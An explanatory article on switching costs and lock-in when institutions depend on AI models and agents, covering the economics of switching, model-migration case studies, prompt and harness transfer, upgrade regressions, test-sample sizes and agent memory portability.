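# Switching costs and lock-in of AI models and agents in institutions

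## What does it mean to be locked in to an AI model?

A user is locked in to a product when switching costs keep them from moving to a better or cheaper one. Switching costs are everything the user must spend or lose to move, including money, staff time, data that will not transfer, and mistakes made while learning the replacement. Economists have studied lock-in in mainframe computers, bank accounts, railway gauges and typewriter keyboards. Companies, hospitals, banks and governments now rely on AI models for daily work, so they could become locked in to those models too.

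A model version is a fixed set of trained weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), released under its own name on a given date. Most institutions never hold the weights. A company called the provider runs the model, and the institution's software sends it requests through an interface called an API, usually over the internet. The provider can stop serving a version. The date it does so is the version's retirement, and the earlier announcement is its deprecation. With an open-weight model, by contrast, users can download the weights and run them on their own machines for as long as they like.

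An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as databases, email or code. The harness is the software that makes the model an agent, and it consists of instructions, tools, memory, permissions and a control loop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness". Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires four things while the agent is working: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

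The language models that institutions use are unverified, meaning that people judge them by tests and experience, and nobody has a proof about their behaviour. A guaranteed-safe component would come with a checkable proof that it meets a stated specification under a stated model of its surroundings, or with a proved bound on the risk that it fails to. A more modest idea is the verified gatekeeper, sometimes called a shield, which is a small proved component that checks an unverified model's actions and blocks or replaces those that break a rule.

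Institutions are deploying unverified models now, and proofs of this kind may become affordable only later, if ever. Institutions lose little by deploying early if models stay easy to replace, but if their dependence becomes hard to undo, a guaranteed component may be too expensive to install by the time it is available. Switching costs also matter before any proof exists. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a customer who monitors a vendor's AI system and discovers harm. When switching costs are high, that customer has little recourse, so the vendor faces less market pressure to reduce the harm.

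### A line of code or a mainframe

A model can be seen as a replaceable part, because the customer's program names a model in each request and changing that name sends the work to a different one. Macedo counts independence from any specific model as a property of a harness and treats switching between models as one of its control mechanisms. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, makes a similar argument about the economics of business software. A firm that writes its own applications with AI help no longer depends on an application vendor but does depend on an AI provider. Klotz thinks the new dependence is weaker, because several providers offer comparable capabilities and the firm keeps its code. This argument is conceptual, not based on measured migrations, and mostly concerns models that help write software. A model that makes decisions inside the finished software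 could be harder to remove. Still, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model.

The opposite view is that changing the model's name takes one line but is the smallest part of switching. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that applications built around one model's idiosyncrasies may be costly to "transplant". Developers adjust instructions by trial and error until a particular version of the model behaves as intended, and other programs come to rely on the form of its output. A replacement may be better on average and still bring regressions, which are tasks that the old model handled reliably and the new one does not.

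The feared outcome of lock-in is a system like the old government mainframe, which is hard to replace. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified 11 critical federal systems most in need of modernisation, which were between 23 and 60 years old. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) also found that agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems it followed up from a 2019 list. Modernisation is difficult partly because few people still know COBOL, the business programming language in which many such systems are written. Klotz points to undocumented interdependencies and implicit business rules, which are hard to specify formally. In the worst case, the running program is the only complete record of what it must do. Other systems also rely on its output. The National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization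 of Its Critical Legacy Systems* quotes GAO on one taxpayer database, written in COBOL and assembly language, on which many tax processes depend directly or indirectly. Failed attempts to modernise use up money and patience. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three efforts to modernise its health records system before beginning a fourth in 2017, which it paused in 2023 after installing the new system at five medical centres.

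Vendors cause little of this. The agencies are stuck mainly with their own accumulated rules and connections, which can build up around a language model too. If an insurer lets a model pick out claims that look odd, and nobody writes down what "odd" means, the insurer now has an implicit business rule. But instructions to a language model are in ordinary language, so another model or employee can at least read them. An agency that owns its mainframe can keep it for sixty years, whereas the customer of a hosted model must move when the provider retires it, even if the customer isn't ready.

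### When does switching pay?

Economists studied switching costs long before language models existed. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, says that a switching cost arises whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to duplicate for a new one. Examples include closing one bank account and opening another, and learning a new software package.

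Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, separate learning costs from transactional costs. Someone who has learned to use two products can then switch between them freely, whereas a transactional cost recurs at every switch, including a switch back. For example, a team that has learned to work with two AI models keeps that knowledge, but a hospital that needs a new safety review for every change of model has to pay for each review.

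The product's price is a poor guide to these costs. Varian's *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* cites a study of the large software packages that firms use to run accounts, stock and orders. Installing one cost eleven times its purchase price, counting infrastructure, consultants and retraining. Varian reserves the term lock-in for cases where switching has become "virtually unthinkable". The definition used here is broader and includes buyers who regularly consider switching but sensibly decide against it.

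A simple rule describes that decision. Let $S$ be the one-time switching cost, $g$ the monthly gain from the new choice, and $T$ the number of months for which the new choice will last before the buyer has to choose again. Leaving aside interest and risk, the buyer should switch when

$$gT > S.$$

Suppose a company pays 100,000 a month for its model, a rival offers equal quality for 30% less, and switching would cost 400,000. Then $g$, the monthly saving, is 30,000. If the company expects to use the new model for 12 months, it would save 360,000, which is less than the cost of switching, so it should stay. If it expects to use the new model for 18 months, it would save 540,000 and should switch. The break-even point is a little over 13 months.

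The same inequality limits what the incumbent can charge. A buyer will accept a monthly premium of up to $S/T$ over the rival's price, which is 70,000 in the example. With a 12-month horizon, the incumbent can add about 33,300, so it can charge 100,000 without losing the customer. With an 18-month horizon, it can add only about 22,200, so it loses the customer if it charges more than about 92,200. A teaching page from the Tuck School of Business gives a consumer example: if leaving a telephone company costs a customer $100, the company can charge that customer premiums with a total present value of $99.

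Sellers compete for the chance to charge locked-in customers a premium, and the resulting low initial price can offset that premium. Farrell and Klemperer show this with two identical sellers, one customer and two periods. Supplying the product costs a seller $c_1$ in the first period and $c_2$ in the second, and the customer's switching cost is $s$. In the second period the rival cannot profitably charge less than $c_2$, so the seller that won the customer in the first period charges just under $c_2 + s$. Both sellers foresee this profit and compete for it in the first period, which drives the first price down to $c_1 - s$. Over both periods the customer pays $c_1 + c_2$, the same as without a switching cost.

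This result does not hold with ordinary demand, because customers buy too much at the low first price and too little at the high second one. Klemperer reports that in most theoretical models switching costs raise profits and lower social welfare, but he concedes that convincing empirical evidence is scarce. Farrell and Klemperer describe some direct evidence of incumbents' advantage, a study by Shane Greenstein of federal mainframe purchases in the 1970s. Agencies tended to return to their existing vendor even after Greenstein controlled for other influences on the choice. The two-period model gives AI buyers a reason not to be reassured by low introductory prices, which can come from ordinary competition or from competition for customers whom sellers expect to lock in.

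### Fast progress cuts both ways

Rapid improvement in AI widens $g$, because the alternatives get better and cheaper, but it also shortens $T$, because each alternative is soon out of date. If the company in the example expects a still better model within six months, a switch costing 400,000 pays only when it saves more than 66,700 a month, so the rival must be about two thirds cheaper. A buyer can therefore rationally skip one good offer after another.

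How far this deters switching depends on how much of $S$ is a learning cost. If 250,000 of the 400,000 goes on a reusable set of tests and on rewriting the harness to accept any model, the next switch costs 150,000 and pays for itself in five months at the same monthly saving. A company that expects to switch several times might therefore accept a loss on the first switch, which a company considering only that switch would not make.

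The gain $g$ can also come from something other than a lower bill. For a guaranteed-safe component, it would be the expected harm avoided each month, minus any extra price and any loss of performance. If the component costs 20,000 more a month and prevents 50,000 of expected harm, $g$ is again 30,000 and the earlier arithmetic applies. But the harm may fall on patients, claimants or the public. A buyer who does not bear that harm will leave it out of $g$, and may then stay with the unverified model even where society would gain from the switch.

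### Lock-in across a whole market

So far we have treated each buyer's choice separately. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied increasing returns, where a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Chance gives one side a lead, the lead attracts more drivers, and eventually everyone drives on that side. Nobody can predict which side will win, and small inducements to individual drivers will not reverse the result.

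Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces Arthur's model with numbers. Half of the adopters prefer technique A and half prefer B, and an adopter's favourite is worth two extra points. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technique add one point to its value. Once A leads by more than twenty adoptions, even the people who prefer B do better with A, and the market is locked in. In a variant with a worse outcome, everyone has the same tastes. A starts at 10 points and gains one for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains three. After about thirty adoptions, B would be worth more than A with the same number, but the first adopter chooses A and so does everyone after. After ninety adoptions, people receive 19 points from A, where B would have given them 31.

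Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck in this way. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three situations that are often all called lock-in. An early choice may last without doing any harm, it may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time, or it may be an avoidable error, where people failed to reach a better arrangement that was both known and feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the avoidable error as a market failure, and they consider it rare. In Arthur's example, they argue, the owner of technique B could sell below cost to early adopters and recover the money later. They add that keeping old equipment is often sensible, since running it can cost less than buying and running its replacement.

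Puffert replies that in the historical cases, neither sellers nor buyers usually had the foresight to know which technique deserved the subsidy. That seems right for guaranteed-safe AI, since nobody yet knows what the components will cost or which tasks they will be able to do. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, an institution that adopts an unverified model today and regrets it in ten years has not necessarily made an avoidable error. Building a system from which the model cannot be removed is harder to excuse, because the institution can foresee that it may want to remove it. Liebowitz and Margolis's optimism also depends on decision-makers facing the consequences of their choices, which is doubtful when the harm falls on third parties.

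### Five layers of dependence

A hospital can be "locked in to an AI model" in several ways, which have different remedies. Lecture slides from National Chiao Tung University (2006), based on Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's work on the information economy, sort lock-in by source and describe how each kind changes over time. Lock-in from durable equipment declines as the equipment ages, while lock-in from training on one brand and from stored information rises. For AI models, it helps to separate five layers of lock-in.

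1. **The model version.** Instructions, output formats and the staff's sense of where the model goes wrong all fit one set of weights. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) calls part of this learning-based lock-in: know-how gained on one model does not carry over completely, so an unfamiliar one needs recalibration.

2. **The provider.** Contracts, stored conversations and hosted memory tie a customer to a company even when another company's model would do the work. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that as the price of model output falls towards that of a commodity, profits migrate to this surrounding interface and stored state. Providers describe tools to their models in different formats, and each difference needs adapter work. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, removes some of that work but leaves matters such as authentication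 partly specific to a provider. Open weights loosen this layer further, because the user can change host or become the host. They do nothing for know-how tied to the version.

3. **The harness.** An institution that owns its harness can try another model inside it. One that rents the harness and the model as a single product may have to replace both. Macedo's point that a harness does not require a specific model is a point about definition, and it leaves open how many working harnesses have in fact grown around one.

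4. **Approvals.** Changing a part can oblige an institution to repeat the security, safety or legal approval of the whole system, which is recertification. Klotz notes that European rules for financial services, critical infrastructure and medical devices impose certification and documentation requirements that established vendors spent years learning to satisfy. Better engineering does not necessarily shorten a review.

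5. **People's skills.** Staff learn to work with the AI system and may forget how to work without it. Manual fallback is the ability to do the work without the system, and it needs people, skills and records. Losing it creates dependence on having some AI system, even if the institution can change models in an afternoon.

A single change can affect some layers but not others. An upgrade from the same provider replaces the version and may require recertification, but the contract stays in place. Moving an open-weight model to a different host changes the provider but should leave the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. Replacing a language model with a guaranteed-safe component would probably affect all five layers, partly because such a component needs a written specification, and much of the work institutions now give to language models has never had one.

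## How much work is it to swap the model behind an application?

A swap usually means changing a few settings as well as the model's name. Anthropic's *Migration guide* calls Claude Opus 5 a "drop-in upgrade" for Claude Opus 4.8 but lists two changes that break existing code. Developers moving to Claude Sonnet 5 must remove any custom value for temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, because Anthropic's API rejects requests that contain one. Software can do part of this work. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, ignores the temperature setting, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* and a similar guide from OpenAI each give a command that tells a coding agent to make the edits. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) found that a forced migration added a median of only six lines to open-source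 applications that only send prompts to a model.

Finding out whether the application still works is harder. A team has to choose a replacement, check its output, perhaps rewrite the prompt (the instructions and examples the application sends with each request), and release the change without harming users.

### Replacing Claude 3 Haiku at Verint

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells software to call centres, replaced the model behind one of its products. The product answers questions for call-centre staff while they deal with customers, and it handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement.

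Each request contains a question and a ranked set of source texts. The model must answer only from those sources, cite them, and return the answer in XML, a labelled format that the rest of the software can read. If the sources don't contain the answer, the model should set a flag that means "I don't know".

Verint first removed every model that failed its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and the location of data. Eleven candidates remained.

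| Candidate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B (OpenAI) | Dropped: did not reliably produce the XML format |
| Nova Micro and Nova Lite (Amazon), Gemma 3 27B (Google) | Dropped: no confident improvement in correctness |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Dropped: too slow |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Anthropic), Nova Pro (Amazon) | Passed, but expensive and missing from some regions |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | Passed, but missing from most regions |
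| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | Chosen for requests that include files |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | Chosen as the main replacement |

Two models were eliminated for format problems before their answers were compared. Qwen3-32B had the same problems at first, but adding examples of correct output to its prompt fixed them.

Verint counted refusals separately from errors because it would rather tell a customer "I don't know" than something false. Standard graders usually mark both as wrong. On Verint's test questions, Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer 11.7% of the time and Qwen3-32B 3.2%. A lower refusal rate is an improvement only if the extra answers are right, so Verint had to consider correctness as well.

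Claude 3.5 Sonnet's median response time was 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the old model. A simple program checked style by searching the answers for phrases such as "according to", which Verint doesn't want its staff to read out. Verint switched off Qwen3-32B's mode for reasoning at length before answering, because it raised the model's rate of style faults on Verint's questions from 2.1% to 7.5%.

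Verint made the rest of the decision based on price and regional availability. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most correct answers, but it was in the highest price tier and available in only one of the four regions outside the United States that Verint listed. Qwen3-32B was available in all four, counting regions where Verint could host it itself, and it was cheaper and faster than the model it replaced. It could not process files, so Verint added Nova 2 Lite for that. Verint left its old provider and got a better service for less money, but its next migration will involve two models instead of one.

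### Correcting an imperfect grader

People could not read all the candidate models' answers, so Verint had another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, grade them. Casey and colleagues corrected for its grading mistakes in four steps.

1. Three people graded a sample of answers, and the team compared their verdicts with the automatic ones. On Verint's own questions, people judged 40 answers correct, of which the grader passed 37. They judged 14 wrong, of which the grader passed 5.

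2. From these counts the team estimated two rates: $a$, the chance that the grader passes a correct answer, and $b$, the chance that it passes a wrong one. To allow for the small sample, the calculation adds one imaginary case to each count. This gives $a = 38/42 \approx 0.905$ and $b = 6/16 = 0.375$.

3. The grader then marked every model's answers, and Bayes' theorem turned each mark into a probability that the answer was really correct:

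$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a}{a+b} \approx 0.71, \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{1-a}{2-a-b} \approx 0.13.$$

4. The team averaged these probabilities for each model and took the difference from Claude 3 Haiku. It repeated the calculation many times with slightly different values of $a$ and $b$, which produced a range for the difference as well as a single estimate.

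The formula in step 3 starts by assuming that any answer is as likely to be wrong as right, which pulls the estimates towards the middle. The grader passed 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers on Verint's questions, which the correction reduced to 60.8%. Yet about three quarters of the answers that people checked were correct. If $q$ is the true share of correct answers, the grader should pass a share $aq + b(1-q)$, and setting this equal to 0.819 gives $q \approx 0.84$. So 60.8% is a poor estimate of how often the service is right. The correction treats all models alike, so it keeps their order but makes the gaps between them look smaller.

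It also assumes that the grader errs equally often on every model's answers. The grader is a Claude model and might favour answers from other Claude models, which would have raised the old model's score and made the improvement from switching to Qwen look smaller than it was.

Verint's written procedure removes models that are measurably worse than the old one. In practice it also removed Nova Lite and Gemma 3, whose average scores were slightly higher than the old model's, because the ranges for the score differences included zero. Verint was therefore applying a stricter rule that required clear evidence that a candidate was better. Many adequate models will fail that rule when there are only a few hundred test questions, so a small test set can keep a customer with its current model even when good alternatives exist.

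The three human graders also disagreed about what "correct" means. One question asked which benefits a person could claim after voluntary redundancy, and the model's answer left out some of them. Two graders accepted it and one did not. The graders first tried to fail only omissions that would cause the user a problem, but found this too ambiguous, so they decided to fail any incomplete list. By then the service had been running for over two years with part of its specification unwritten.

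### Does the old prompt still work?

Verint had tuned its prompt for Claude 3 Haiku. Casey and colleagues tested five alternatives on Nova 2 Lite: two written by hand, one from an Amazon tool and two from an automatic optimiser. None was clearly better overall than the old prompt, which had carried over "surprisingly well". The prompt from Amazon's tool lowered correctness on a set of public questions by about three points. The optimiser's prompts raised correctness by seven to eight points on Verint's own questions but not on the public ones, and they made the model answer "I don't know" at least three times as often on Verint's questions.

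In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the loss from reusing a prompt on a new model "both common and severe". They measure this loss against the new model's score with the best prompt they could find for it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, GPT-4o solved 91.1%. OpenAI's o3 solved 92.3% with a prompt written for GPT-4o and 98.4% with its own. A company that switched to o3 without changing its prompt would have missed about six percentage points of possible improvement on this test, but would still have done slightly better than before.

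With the old prompt, o3 and the cheaper o4-mini each beat GPT-4o on four of the five programming tests in *PromptBridge* and trailed it by less than two points on the other. Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker open-weight model from Meta, solved 68.7% of HumanEval with the old prompt and 79.9% after Wang and colleagues' software adapted the prompt. The adaptation recovered about half the loss relative to GPT-4o, and the rest is presumably due to Llama's lower ability.

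Prompts tuned closely to one model don't seem to help another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a test in which each of 11 models used prompts optimised for the other ten. Accuracy was on average 1.4 points lower than with each model's ordinary prompt.

Small losses still matter if other software depends on the output. Tursio sells a search tool that turns questions in ordinary language into database queries. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Migration* that Tursio's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model they were written for, but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models followed instructions more literally and did not infer what the prompts left unsaid. For example, GPT-4.1 did not sort the results by date when asked for a trend "over time". Tursio's software could not read the format of some of GPT-4.5-preview's answers. GPT-4.1 passed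 every test after the company rewrote the prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page.

A search at Tursio triggers 33 model calls on average. If each call had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, about 3% of searches would contain a failure. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes business applications in which one question may pass through separate prompts for safety checks, classification, rewriting, answering and formatting. A new model can change how any of these prompts works, so each needs its own test.

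The part of a prompt that describes the task transfers better than the part that controls the output. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from Amazon, where models extract attributes such as colour and screen size from product listings. Prompts reused word for word scored about 0.5 to 1.6 F1 points lower than the best rewritten prompt that also used only text. F1 is a score that combines missed attributes with wrong ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewriting gained about half a point but raised the cost of each request from 5 to 16 cents.

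### Better on average, worse on some tasks

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often upgrades bring regressions across GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, three successive OpenAI models. They used 900 public test items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 tests of following exact instructions. They put each item to each model 50 times, changing only the model's name, and collected 135,000 answers.

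The repeated runs are needed because a model may get the same item right on one run and wrong on the next. Xu and Wu counted a change as reliable only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. They tested for chance with Fisher's exact test, corrected to keep false alarms to about 5% of the items flagged. An item would count as a regression if the old model got it right in 45 of 50 runs and the new one in 30. A fall from 30 to 12 would also count, even though the old model never handled that item reliably, so this definition of regression is wider than the one given earlier. As a check, they shuffled the two models' labels 1,000 times, repeated the analysis, and found essentially no changes.

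The upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average on all three tests:

| Test | Change in average score | Items reliably improved | Items reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |

A company that looked only at the averages would have approved this upgrade, but a task that some of its users relied on might have stopped working. These percentages are probably higher than in most routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, rather than items that every model always gets right, which can't reveal a change.

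Many regressions concern format. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 under looser marking, which forgives differences in surface format. A person reading the answers would hardly notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes similar problems in a small manual comparison of Claude models. One model wrote JavaScript where the prompt asked for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data.

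Running each test once is not enough to find these regressions. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable regressions across all their comparisons. When they picked one run per model at random, only 87 of these appeared as a change from right to wrong, along with 88 other such changes that were not reliable regressions.

It would help to know in advance which requests an upgrade will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested small open-weight models for warning signs such as low confidence or a large shift in the probabilities of possible answers. Some signs helped on some tasks, but none worked on all of them. Most also require access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

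### How many tests rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that a new model fails in no more than one case in 10,000. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean run, the hospital can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The limit is where

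$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the hospital needs about 47,000 tests in total with no second failure.

Running the tests costs little compared with having people judge the answers. A Tursio search uses about 6,000 input tokens (words or pieces of words) and 1,000 output tokens. At Claude Opus 5's list price of \$5 per million input tokens and \$25 per million output tokens, each search costs about 5.5 cents, so 30,000 tests cost about \$1,650. If a person needs two minutes to judge each answer, judging them all takes 1,000 hours.

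An automatic grader reduces the number of answers people have to check. At the rates estimated for Verint's grader, it would miss 37.5% of failures, so the hospital would need 48,000 tests instead of 30,000. It would also wrongly reject nearly 10% of good answers, leaving about 4,600 answers for people to check. The miss rate is uncertain because it was estimated from only 14 wrong answers. Casey and colleagues' 90% range runs from 19% to 58%, and at 58% the hospital would need about 71,000 tests.

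The tests must also be separate cases drawn from the hospital's real work. Xu and Wu collected 45,000 answers from each model, but on only 900 items, so their results are good evidence about those items but weak evidence about rare failures elsewhere. If a model passes all 300 cases in a test set, a typical size for a company's own, that rules out only failure rates above 1%. In a service with 5.3 million chats a month, a 1% rate would mean 53,000 failures, and even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 530. The 1% bound doesn't cover an attacker who searches for inputs that cause failure, and it no longer holds when the work changes or a new model version arrives.

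### Code is cheap and evaluation is not

Testing continues into the rollout. *AI Assurance* recommends treating a change of model as a full release of the product. Until the provider retires the old model, a team can return to it if something goes wrong, or send only the riskiest requests back to it. Sheng and Lu tested the second approach as a proof of concept. A model may need repeated checks even if its name stays the same. In *Test Before You Deploy*, database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that Anthropic had changed something without notice, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure.

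For a simple application, the code change takes hours, and coding agents can do much of it. Staff spend most of their time on prompts and evaluation. Venkataraman and colleagues estimate that manual prompt work at Amazon took about 60 person-days per model, and their automated system cut this to two. The system depended on 128,000 labelled examples that Amazon already had, about half of which people had checked. Its turnaround times exclude governance review and rollout. At Tursio, the first migration took a couple of months. Tripathi and colleagues then built a set of 110 test questions and a fixed procedure, which reduced the time to a couple of weeks.

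Writing test questions and grading rules is mostly a learning cost, while running the tests, judging doubtful answers and repeating formal approvals are transactional costs. Both depend on how much assurance the institution wants. Verint could compare candidates with a few hundred questions, but a hospital worried about rare, serious errors might need tens of thousands.

Many teams seem to skip most of the testing when they swap models. Kim examined commit messages, the notes developers attach to code changes, and found that only 4.5% mention an evaluation or a regression test. Teams that skip testing can truthfully report that switching took little work, but they have not checked what the new model gets wrong.

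## Are agents harder to move than simple applications?

An application that only sends prompts to a model has little to carry over besides the prompt and a few settings. An agent also has tools, memory, permissions and a record of past work, and its builders have usually adjusted these while watching one particular model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness, the software around the model, into eight components, and treats two components as separate if one can fail while the other works. For example, a sandbox limits which files and networks an agent can reach, while permissions determine which actions inside those limits need a person's approval. If the permissions are too loose, an agent can delete the wrong records even though the sandbox is working.

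The table below adapts their division and adds the state that a provider stores for its customer.

| Part of the agent | What survives a change of model | What needs rebuilding or checking |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text | Wording that corrects the old model's habits |
| Tool connections | The tools and their interfaces | Tool descriptions, and tools that the new model handles badly |
| Stored memory | Transcripts and structured records | Notes that the old model wrote |
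| Skills (saved procedures) | Procedures written as text or code | Procedures trained into weights |
| Permissions and sandbox | The rules and technical barriers | The judgement about which actions are safe without approval |
| Logs | The record of what the old model did | The sense of what normal behaviour looks like |
| State held by the provider | Whatever the customer can export | Everything else |

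Some agents save procedures, called skills, for later use, and how easily a skill moves to a new model depends on how it is stored. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on such agents, rates skills written in ordinary language as portable between models, and skills written as code as portable wherever the new model can call the same software. Some agents store a skill as an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one base model, and an adapter works only with that model.

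### Does memory survive an upgrade?

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested what happens when a new model inherits an old model's memory. They wrote 48 artificial work histories with 160 questions about each, and made the answers random codes so no model could know them from training. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each answered the questions from memory it had written itself and from memory the other had written.

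The memory took several forms, including the full transcript, notes that the model wrote in ordinary language, and structured records with fixed fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date.

| Memory | Written by | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured records | Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Structured records | Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
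| Notes | Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Full transcript | – | 71.2% | 91% |

The structured records moved without loss. Qwen and Llama both scored about 47% with Qwen's notes and 34% to 38% with Llama's, so which model wrote the notes mattered far more than whether the same model read them. Goyal and Ray describe the notes as strongly coupled to the model that wrote them because Qwen did 13.3 points worse with Llama's notes than with its own, but Llama did 9.9 points better with Qwen's. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style recovered none of the loss in a partial test. About 80% of the notes' shortfall came from facts the model left out when it first wrote them.

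An agent upgraded from Llama to Qwen would therefore still lack the information Llama had left out. Its accuracy would fall from 37.6% to 33.9%, even though Qwen performs much better than Llama with a full transcript.

Whether a team can repair the damage depends on what it kept. In all 48 histories, repairs that used only the old notes failed to bring the new model to 90% of the accuracy it had with notes of its own. With the transcripts, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama reached it in none, because it hit its output limit before finishing. Keeping every transcript is an inexpensive way to protect against bad notes, but it creates a privacy risk, and a hospital may have to delete some of them.

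Search indexes also need care. Many agents find old passages with an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. When Goyal and Ray replaced this model and re-indexed everything, accuracy rose by 11.9 points. It rose by only 5.0 points when they re-indexed half, and the system gave no error message. Full re-indexing cost about 1.3 cents per history.

These results come from two small models, and Goyal and Ray designed the structured records to fit the kinds of facts in their histories. A real agent will encounter facts that its records have no field for.

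### Does a tuned harness work with another model?

Most transfer experiments run a harness tuned for the old model on the new one and compare it with an untuned harness. Fewer measure how much better the agent would do with a harness rebuilt for the new model than with the transferred one. A customer thinking of switching also needs to know that difference, which is the tuning lost in the move.

In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically tuned a harness for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Their software ran practice tasks, recorded which part of the harness seemed responsible for each failure, and edited that part. The model's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, rose from 72.2% to 80.6%. The researchers then gave the same harness to six other models without retuning it. All six improved, by an average of 10 points, slightly more than GPT-5.3-Codex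 had gained. GPT-4.1 gained least, at 3.8 points, and the open-weight model GLM-5 gained most, going from 50.0% to 73.3%.

The test set had only 18 tasks, so each task counts for 5.6 points, and two of the six gains are smaller than that. Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also didn't tune a new harness for any of the six, so the experiment shows that old tuning still helps, but not how much a new harness would add.

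Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a rough comparison of that kind in *Harness²*. They refined a harness for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and gave it unchanged to three other models. GLM-5's score on coding tasks rose from 58.5 to 75.8. In a separate experiment, one round of refinement for GLM-5 itself raised its score to 77.1, so the transferred harness delivered most of that improvement. Stronger models gained less. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 points on coding and 1.1 on office work, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 0.3 on coding and 6.4 on office work.

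One reason to discount these gains is that Xu and colleagues' software refines the harness separately for each task and has the editing model write verified facts about that task's files into it. Any model could use those facts on the same task, so part of the gain may come from passing on answers to hard sub-questions. An institution whose tasks change every day would benefit less from those answers.

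*SkillSentry* (2026) compares guidance learned on another model with guidance learned on the model using it, across two Claude models and two GPT models. It reports that the borrowed guidance was 94.2% as effective. This figure appears to be a ratio of success rates, which understates the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 57.2% of tasks without guidance, about 70% with borrowed guidance and 74.1% with its own, so borrowing preserved roughly three quarters of the improvement.

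Skills transfer best when they leave little for the model to interpret. In *ContractSkill*, Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had models write procedures for tasks on websites and turned each one into a contract that lists what must be true before the procedure starts, the steps, the evidence that each step worked, and what to do if it didn't. When a step failed, a checking program located it and the system repaired only that part. When two models, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3.5-Plus, used each other's repaired skills on VisualWebArena, a set of realistic web tasks, they succeeded 80.4% of the time, against 32.6% with skills they had written themselves.

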